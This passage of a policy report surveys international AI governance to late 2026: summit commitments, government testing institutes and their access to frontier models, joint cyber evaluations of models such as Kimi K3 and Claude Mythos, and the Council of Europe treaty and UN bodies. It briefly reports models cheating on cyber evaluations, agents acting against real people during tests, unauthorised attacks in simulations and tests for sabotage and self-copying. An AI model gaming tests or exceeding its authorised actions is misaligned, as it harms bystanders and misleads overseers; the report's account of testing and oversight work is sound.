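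3. not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

FE News reported that companies without a framework had to publish one before the Paris summit. Many did, according to CSIS. Meta, for instance, published its framework a week beforehand. But none of the companies presented its framework at the summit; they showed new products instead.

The first promise, to publish a document, is the easiest to keep and the easiest for outsiders to check. The third matters far more, but usually only a company's own staff can tell whether it has stayed within its limits, which the company chose and can change later. Even if every company published its document, outsiders would therefore learn little about whether any of them had kept the third promise.

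Regulators have since taken up the idea in the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, which both call for similar documents from developers. This may be the Seoul summit's most useful result for regulation. Companies had already written most of the required documents when legislators asked for them, which made it harder to argue that the task was impossible.

The companies promised less in New Delhi. They agreed to publish anonymised information on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effect on jobs, and to improve their tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures. Better tests could help people whose languages AI handles badly, and might expose safeguards that work in English but fail in Hindi. But neither promise obliges a company to hold back a dangerous model, and both are so loose that compliance is hard to judge.

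### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific report. It summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the report. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, where ministers agreed to work together on future reports. More than a hundred people contributed to the first full edition, published shortly before the Paris summit.

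The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. Time magazine reported that 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including the UK, China and the EU, but that the United States declined. The US had supported the first edition.

The US endorsed a summit declaration that did not mention severe risks and, in the same month, declined to back a report that examined them. A government can back the report without accepting all its findings or changing any policy, so the US gained little by refusing. The administration's general dislike of international AI bodies explains both decisions better than indifference to the risks does, since the administration was testing models for dangerous cyber abilities by that summer.

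The report can continue without American support. It has a chair, a staff and a regular publication date. The plan for shared risk thresholds had none of these, which may explain why the report has outlasted it.

### From safety to investment

The later summits disappointed many people who had welcomed the one at Bletchley. Scott (2025) argued in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* that competition had become the "North Star" for lawmakers around the world. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". CSIS pointed out that models had become much more capable since Bletchley, so the need for safeguards had grown while leaders talked about it less.

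The hosts used the later summits to attract money. France announced more than €109 billion in investments, and von der Leyen presented a €200 billion plan for European AI in her Paris speech. Fortune put the financial boost from the New Delhi summit at about $200 billion and called the week "thinner on binding commitments".

Others thought the first summit had been too narrow. In *Expert Comment*, three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the Paris declaration's move away from the focus on AI safety, but thought the summit had missed an opportunity for global governance. The British government had limited the Bletchley summit to about 100 people from some 30 countries, while more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part in Paris. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and twelve endorsed the one from New Delhi. A government with no frontier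 developers and little computing power may reasonably care more about access to AI than about the testing of models in California.

Wider membership is a good reason to add subjects to a declaration, but it does not explain why the earlier subjects disappeared, because Brazil, India, Kenya, Indonesia and China had all endorsed the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm. India could have repeated the warning alongside the passages on access and skills, although some of the new endorsers, or the United States, might then not have endorsed the declaration.

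The New Delhi declaration also does little for the countries it was meant to help, because it commits nobody to provide money, chips or computing time. Fortune reported that many participants had hoped for a way to stop a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of AI's benefits, and that some left with mixed feelings. Safety campaigners and poorer countries have a similar complaint, since both wanted promises that somebody could later check.

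After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the series so that governments could concentrate on existing international bodies. The summits have continued, and Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. Governments did not agree on an agenda for it in New Delhi, so the Swiss government could bring back the unfinished work on thresholds. It would have to choose between a text that names specific risks but has fewer endorsers and another that nearly everyone can accept.

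## How government institutes test models together, and who gets access

The Bletchley and Seoul summits led to a small group of government bodies that test AI models. British and American testers have kept working together under Trump, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed a Chinese model. Neither country's testers have the legal power to make a developer hand over a model. The European Commission has had that power since August 2026, but the EU's cybersecurity agency waited months longer than British testers for access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

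### From access to results

A government test of an unreleased model usually goes roughly like this:

1. The developer and the institute sign a voluntary agreement on access.
2. The developer provides the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed.
3. Testers choose tasks and adjust prompts, tools and computing time until the model performs as well as it can.
4. They run each task several times and check the records of what the model did.
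5. They give the results to the developer, which decides what to fix.
6. The institute publishes some of the results.

Removing the safeguards matters because testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. Computing time also matters, because a model that fails a task after an hour may solve it after ten. A test that stops too early can make a dangerous model look harmless.

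Step 4 guards against the opposite error, overestimating a model's skill. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can get a high score without the skill the task was meant to measure. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

Testers disagree about how much to publish. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold dangerous datasets and details of how to bypass safeguards. Outsiders therefore see only part of the work. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models not yet released.

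Institutes share methods more freely than results. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and several other national institutes use it, including the American one (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Two institutes with the same software can repeat each other's tests without exchanging a company's secrets.

### AISI, CAISI and the AI Office compared

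| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Part of the British government, with no statute of its own | Part of NIST, under the commerce secretary | Part of the European Commission |
| Can it demand a model? | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff by 2025 | Its own staff, with evaluators from other agencies | About 140, of whom about 40 work on safety |
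| Money | £100 million to start with in 2023 | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access before release | By agreement with leading developers | By agreement with at least five developers | Mainly developers' documents, though it can demand more |

The budgets cover different periods and tasks, so they indicate size only roughly. Still, Britain has spent heavily on a body with no powers. The EU's safety staff is small but has strong powers. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* counts 36 people in the team that began enforcing the AI Act's model rules.

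AISI's lack of powers has some advantages, because a developer can show AISI an embarrassing flaw without handing evidence to a body that might fine it. The AI Office, by contrast, has to persuade companies to be open while building possible cases against them.

### The US-UK agreement and the first joint tests

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. The US institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August.

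The first unreleased model the institutes tested together was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published the results in November 2024, and a test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. For o1, each institute ran its own tasks in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. This let them cover more ground and compare findings, but they were not simply repeating one experiment.

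In the American part of the cyber test, o1 tried 40 public challenges, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or decoding something. It solved 18 (45%), compared with 14 for the best earlier model in the comparison. Three of the 18 were cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved. Other researchers can easily check public challenges, but the solutions may also be in a model's training data, which is one reason AISI writes private ones.

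### What the new names changed

In February 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or free speech. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, but also continued its research on loss of control. It has since published tests of whether models would sabotage safety research and whether they can copy themselves.

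The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. FedScoop described its main role as "more or less the same", which was accurate for its testing work. The U.S. Department of Commerce also gave it new tasks, including looking for hidden backdoors in rival countries' systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI is therefore supposed to oppose some of the EU's rules while also serving as its technical partner in another setting.

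The centre has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes much the same duties as the earlier version, with "SI" in place of "AI". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that Trump ordered the use of the term "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch, which is probably the reason for the change. Most people still know the body as CAISI.

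Both governments kept testing models after dropping the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The American institute, CAISI, now has a narrower remit and concentrates on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate in advance, so the two institutes now overlap most on cybersecurity.

### The company agreements of May 2026

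On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before and after release and allow testing on classified systems, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part. CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's policy, and a spokesperson told Axios that both were still in force (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

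Trump signed Executive Order 14409 four weeks after these agreements, so the order added to a testing system that had existed under two presidents since 2024. AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI, so developers were dealing with both institutes at once.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, while the model was still available only through a hosted service. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes two main tests.

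The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model starts with a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, passing a series of milestones. At the last one, it can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open model in June. But Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 tasks.

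The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from the first look around to control of the whole network, and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result on "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

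One success in only ten attempts is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps and the missing final milestone are better evidence that Kimi K3 was behind the American models.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what those models can do without the restrictions ordinary customers face. The safeguards on Kimi K3, the Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. Kimi K3 could therefore be more useful to someone without special access than its scores suggest. The hosted service also limited which tests the institutes could run, and the simulated network had no defenders.

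Even with these limits, governments had useful information a few days before anybody could download the model, though they could not have stopped the release. The testers also needed no early-access agreement with a frontier developer, because Kimi K3 was already public. Chinese models are therefore convenient for American and British testers, who can both study them without asking the White House or a developer for permission to share.

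### The Network

The Network brings government testing bodies together to improve their methods. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. It cannot inspect a company or approve a model, and it has no common safety standard that a model must meet.

In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, teams from the United States, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on general knowledge, ability in several languages and whether it invented answers. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, which is why shared methods matter. If one country reports a score of 60% and another 50%, the gap may come from how the testers worded the instructions or marked the answers, rather than from any difference in the model's behaviour.

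A later exercise, led by Singapore, tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages, including Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. It used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on topics such as crime and privacy. The effectiveness of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI models that graded the answers, so people had to check some of the grading. Literal translation was not enough for requests that made little sense in another culture. In July 2025 the members published an exercise on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

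At a meeting in Canada that summer, the members agreed to continue despite their governments' different policies. The British and American institutes had already changed their names, and the members discussed renaming the group too, but some objected, the head of the South Korean institute told Yoo (2025) in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. The group still changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

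The United States had led the Network until then, but it stayed a member and hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026) said that CAISI would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". A group that works on measurement suits the Trump administration better than one that writes rules, because American methods can spread without binding the United States. The other members benefit from American expertise, but the Network has had to avoid taking a joint position on how safe a model should be.

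The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats scoring and prompting as separate problems. Testers should always score answers by the same rules, because otherwise they will be comparing graders instead of models. They need not always use the same prompts, though, and if the aim is to find the most a model can do, it may be fairer to give each model prompts that suit it and compare their best performances.

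The guide also recommends checking automatic grading against human judgments and watching for models that were trained on the test questions. This is sound advice for a new testing company, but the guide is much less useful for the tests governments care about most, because it leaves out AI agents, attempts to break safeguards and how to interpret results. "The Last Ones" tests an agent, so the guide does not fully cover it. The members plan to work on agents next.

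### Who got Claude Mythos, and when

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute published its test results less than two weeks later. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a multi-step test called "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

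AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit, so it would probably do better with more. However, the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly protected companies on its own once it was inside their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

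A month later AISI tested a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that it also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had failed that simulation completely. Because AISI had access to successive versions, it could see how fast the model was changing.

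The EU had a much longer wait:

| Date in 2026 | British access | EU access |
|---|---|---|
| April | AISI tests Mythos Preview and publishes results | None |
| May | AISI tests a newer version | 30 members of the European Parliament ask for access |
| Around 1 June | | Anthropic offers access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| 12–30 June | US export controls cover Mythos 5 | The same controls apply |
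| Late July | AISI is testing Mythos 5 | Talks on terms continue |
| 2 August | | The Commission's powers over model developers begin |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 but reportedly does not give it to AISI | ENISA does not get it either |
| September | | ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in June, but the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the decision as if access were settled. The export controls then interrupted Anthropic's talks with ENISA, so the company was not responsible for all of the delay.

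AISI and ENISA also had access for different purposes. AISI was measuring how dangerous the model was. ENISA joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that want to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and may use Mythos only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA received. If ENISA's version still has the normal safeguards, the agency cannot repeat AISI's tests properly.

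If an agency takes five months to negotiate access to a closed model, criminals may by then be able to download something nearly as capable. AISI estimated in July that the best open models matched, on cyber tasks, closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in July, three months after Mythos Preview first did.

### Did relationships or legal powers work better?

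Britain clearly got faster access to Mythos because of AISI's relationship with Anthropic. AISI had worked with the company since before the 2024 joint test, had staff who could start at once, and could offer something in return. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. An agency that is still arranging a secure place to run a model cannot match that, whatever its legal powers.

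The effect of the EU's legal powers is harder to judge. In the spring, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would ensure access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. About six weeks after those powers began, ENISA was testing the model. The Next Web presents this as one of the first clear examples of the system the AI Act was meant to create.

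The sequence fits that view, but other evidence fits it less well. Anthropic made its offer two months before the powers took effect, and the Commission thanked it for "constructive collaboration". The Commission has not said that it threatened to use the law. OpenAI had given the Commission access to a model in the spring, though no law required it, and gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The two companies faced the same law in September but had behaved very differently since spring, so a developer's willingness seems to explain more of the difference in speed than the law does.

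The Commission's powers under the AI Act are also limited to models on the EU market. After June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations, so it could have argued that the model was not on that market. The Commission's legal powers are therefore least certain for models that developers consider too dangerous to sell widely. A developer refusing a formal request from the AI Office would test those powers, but no such refusal is publicly known.

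A clear advantage of legal powers is that they remain in force when a developer stops cooperating. In September, AISI reportedly could not test Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American bodies could, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had tested the earlier versions but could do nothing about losing access.

### The White House request of September 2026

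On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason given as "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, points out that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

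The White House dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that developers could again share models early with AISI without getting into trouble with the administration. Neither government has published a full explanation of why the policy changed twice.

The gap probably reduced AISI's testing only slightly. AISI had already paused its riskiest cyber tests because AI agents with internet access had acted against real people and organisations, an incident it reported in August. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it limited that access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of the work only around 1 October. It could still test released models, and on 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out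 unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

But testing after release is too late to fix a flaw before the public can use the model. The request also showed that AISI needs the goodwill of both developers and the US government. The White House had already become involved in other decisions about early access. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's sources said over the summer that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed approval for their lists of early partners. A White House official denied this, telling reporters that such decisions "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026). If CNBC's sources are right, ENISA's place in Project Glasswing may have needed American consent too.

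### How much depends on goodwill

The objection to voluntary testing is that companies can stop whenever it suits them. This objection is stronger after the events of September than it was in the spring, when AISI's early access to Mythos looked like proof that the system worked. Testers who criticise a company too harshly may also lose access to its next model. AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra was unflattering, and there is no public evidence that AISI has softened its findings to keep access, but outsiders can't see its unpublished tests.

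Companies have reasons to continue. Government testers know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a private company may not, and a good report can reassure customers. But these reasons matter less when the US government wants the company to wait.

Ministers and MPs are still debating whether a British statute should make testing compulsory. The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" but wanted to help develop standards with industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a different approach, in which AISI would rely less on early access to models and do more to support private testing companies, set requirements for government buyers and study how to verify what AI agents do. This would keep AISI useful if developers ended its access, but it would not replace that access,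 because private testers also need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

### Cooperation between the UK and the EU

Britain and the EU have similar reasons to want an alternative to relying on Washington. The export controls cut off both, and neither received Mythos 5.1 in September. They already work together in the Network, and both took part in its exercise on languages. The Network's guide refers testers to the EU Code of Practice's requirements for valid and reproducible tests, so the guide's methods can help developers who have to satisfy the AI Office.

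Much of Britain's other cooperation is with individual European countries. AISI began working with Inria, the French computer science institute, in February 2024, and Britain and Germany published a joint statement on AI safety and security in June 2026. No British-EU test of a frontier model comparable to the British-American test of Kimi K3 is publicly known.

The AI Office has a small team but can demand access to models, which AISI, despite its experienced testers, cannot. They could not simply combine AISI's testers with the AI Office's powers, because an agreement that lets AISI see a company's model does not automatically let it show the model to a European regulator, and the AI Office has to protect the trade secrets it obtains. It would be easier to share tasks, software and training for testers. They could also jointly test open models, which requires nobody's permission.

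The Commission and ENISA are planning a standard procedure for access to advanced models. As part of it, they are building a secure testing platform with the Commission's research centre, which they expect to finish by the end of 2026. The platform should remove one cause of the delay over Mythos, since Anthropic and the EU spent part of the summer working out where and how ENISA could run the model safely.

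## The Council of Europe treaty and the United Nations bodies

The summit declarations and the testing agreements are not legally binding on governments. The Council of Europe's AI treaty would be, but it is not in force, and by October 2026 only the EU had ratified it. In August 2025 the United Nations created two AI bodies that are open to the whole world but cannot impose obligations. The United States signed the Council of Europe treaty under President Biden, but under President Trump it voted against the appointment of the UN's scientific panel, which passed by 117 votes to 2.

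### What the treaty requires

The treaty's short name is the Framework Convention on AI, and it covers the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's 46 member states drafted it, and the United States, Canada, Japan and the EU took part in the talks. It binds governments, so a company has duties only if a government imposes them through its own law. A government that ratifies the treaty must

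- assess repeatedly how AI systems could harm human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and act to prevent it;
- make sure that people can find out enough about a system to challenge a decision based on it;
- give them an authority to complain to;
- make sure they know when they are dealing with a machine;
- consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium.

The treaty has no list of high-risk uses, no compute threshold and no fines. Governments that have ratified it meet in a conference that reviews how well they carry it out and can make recommendations. Governments can therefore pass very different laws and still comply. For a CV-screening tool, a government would have to give rejected applicants a realistic way to contest the result, but it would not have to impose the seven steps that the AI Act requires of the seller.

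Governments must apply the treaty's obligations to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government can either apply the obligations or take other measures that serve the same purpose. Norway chose to apply them. The EU declared that it would apply them through the AI Act, so its ratification gave companies no new duties. Ratification also did not hold the EU to the Act's original timetable. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, eight days after its negotiators had agreed to postpone the Act's high-risk rules.

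Governments need not apply the treaty when they protect their national security interests, although they must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty excludes national defence. It also excludes research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception for testing is broader than the one in the AI Act, which covers only planned trials in real-world conditions. An AI agent that broke out of a test and read people's private data would fit the treaty's wording more easily than the Act's.

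### One ratification in two years

The United States, the UK and the EU signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature in Vilnius, Lithuania. Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* lists seven other signatories that day, including Norway and Israel. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, wrote that "Europe's AI Act is going global," according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*.

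The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed in October 2026 that 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty, but only the EU had ratified it. Ten of the states, including Canada, Japan and Switzerland, signed after Trump took office, so the change in US policy did not stop governments from signing.

A three-month wait begins once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified the treaty. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after the wait ends. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council. If enough governments ratified before the end of December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

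None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three European ratifications will probably have to come from the Council's 19 other members, 15 of which have signed. Britain could provide one, which would be a fairly easy way for Andy Burnham to show that he means what he says about international rules. But Parliament's human rights committee found that people in Britain often do not know when AI has affected a decision about them, so the government might have to change some laws first.

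A US signature without ratification has little legal effect. A state that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose before deciding whether to ratify, but it can end that duty by announcing that it will not join, as the US did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. To ratify the Council of Europe treaty, a president would normally need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The US was still listed as a signatory in October 2026, but the treaty imposes no duties on federal agencies or American developers.

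Treaties of this kind are often slow, so Trump may not be the only reason for the AI treaty's slow progress. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which also needed five ratifications, opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect in July 2004. The US signed it at the start but took almost five years to ratify it, even though the president supported it. The AI treaty is moving even more slowly, and governments have less reason to hurry because the US, which has the most AI developers, is unlikely to join.

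### The panel and the dialogue

The US once led the UN's work on AI. In March 2024 the Biden administration sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which was about "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. That September world leaders agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a UN text on technology, to create a scientific panel and a regular meeting on AI governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) settled the details of the panel and the meeting, both of which deal only with civilian AI.

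The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel's annual report summarises existing research and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it.

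The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to all UN members, companies, researchers and campaigners. It alternates between Geneva and New York. Its co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. The summary is not binding, and governments do not have to endorse it.

Neither body has its own budget. Under the resolution, the UN must support them from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations are invited to donate, as long as the gifts are public. An AI company may therefore help pay for a panel that assesses its products. Because both bodies rely on existing UN resources, they are also vulnerable to American decisions about the UN as a whole. The US is supposed to pay 22% of the UN's regular budget, and Trump has cut funding for several international bodies.

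### What they had produced by the end of 2026

The panel presented its first report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. Its co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing, describe the main findings:

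- The US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.
- The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind.
- There are documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health harms.
- Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time it is clear they may be too late.

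The last finding is in slight tension with the panel's refusal to make recommendations. The co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. Refusing to make them is a sensible precaution when one of the most powerful UN members already opposes the panel, but it leaves governments to decide how much evidence is enough. The panel also has to show that it is independent. In February, Britain urged its members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreement. In the week of the report, five critics writing in Tech Policy Press argued that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

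The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In written submissions before the meeting, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A similar difference in priorities had helped push severe risks out of the later summit declarations.

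António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called in his opening speech for "common baselines for frontier systems" and a child safety pledge, under which no company would release an AI system to children without independent oversight and child-specific tests (United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript). He also promised proposals for a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power. The meeting had no power to adopt any of this. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs reported agreement on four broad points: AI has benefits as well as risks, poorer countries need more capacity, AI must respect human rights and protect children, and nobody can govern it alone. Few governments would dispute these points, which give developers no guidance on what to do differently.

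### How governments voted

| Date | Decision | Result | United States | UK and EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Create the panel and the Dialogue | Adopted without a vote | Did not ask for a vote | Joined the consensus |
| 12 February 2026 | Appoint the panel's 40 members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions | Against | In favour |
| Late November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance, in committee | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstentions | Objected | The EU objected |

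The US let the resolution on the two AI bodies pass in August 2025, although it could have opposed it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that, at the same meeting, the US demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote no. Its position on the AI bodies had hardened by February 2026, when it asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members, whom the Assembly might otherwise have appointed without one. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no. America's allies in Europe voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member. The panel includes two Americans, both university researchers.

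Governments split differently in the November vote, which was on a Russian resolution supporting the work of the panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it (Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026)). A Russian diplomat presented it as a text for countries that wanted a digital future not dictated by a few states and corporations. The resolution passed in committee by a much smaller margin after the US and the EU objected, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). The EU has backed both bodies from the start, so it presumably objected to this text or its sponsors.

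### The American objection and the European reply

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, summarized the US position in New Delhi in February 2026: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). He argued that bureaucracy and central control would hold back the use of AI. At the vote that month, the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She also refused to cede authority to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes", and complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "non-transparent way".

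The panel may not prescribe policy and the Dialogue produces a summary, so the complaint about central control does not fit either body as it exists. It makes more sense as a worry about what they could become, since Guterres openly wants common standards for frontier models. The Russian resolution in November gave some support to the concern about authoritarian influence. But the US makes such influence easier when it leaves the drafting to others, and in the vote on that resolution it needed the Europeans, who had stayed involved.

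Europeans reply that no country can manage AI alone and that the panel is valuable because it is independent of governments. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, told the Geneva meeting that political debate about AI was "outpacing the empirical one". He wanted shared evidence to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which countries develop the technology regardless of the consequences (EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU's statement). This is a better answer to the American case for leaving science to others than to the argument about sovereignty, which the EU may find less persuasive because its members have pooled much of theirs.

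The US has still taken some part. It missed the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes, though Microsoft and Meta attended. The next summer it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, where she spoke about wider use of AI and industry's role in setting standards. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)).

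### Whether either can work without the United States

| | Framework Convention | UN panel | UN Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | 40 experts | 163 countries in 2026 |
| Legal force | Binds those that ratify, once in force | None | None |
| Follow-up | Governments review each other | Annual report | Co-chairs' summary |
| US position | Signed, not ratified | Voted against the members | Attended at a junior level |
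| Next date | None fixed | Report for May 2027 | New York, 3–4 May 2027 |

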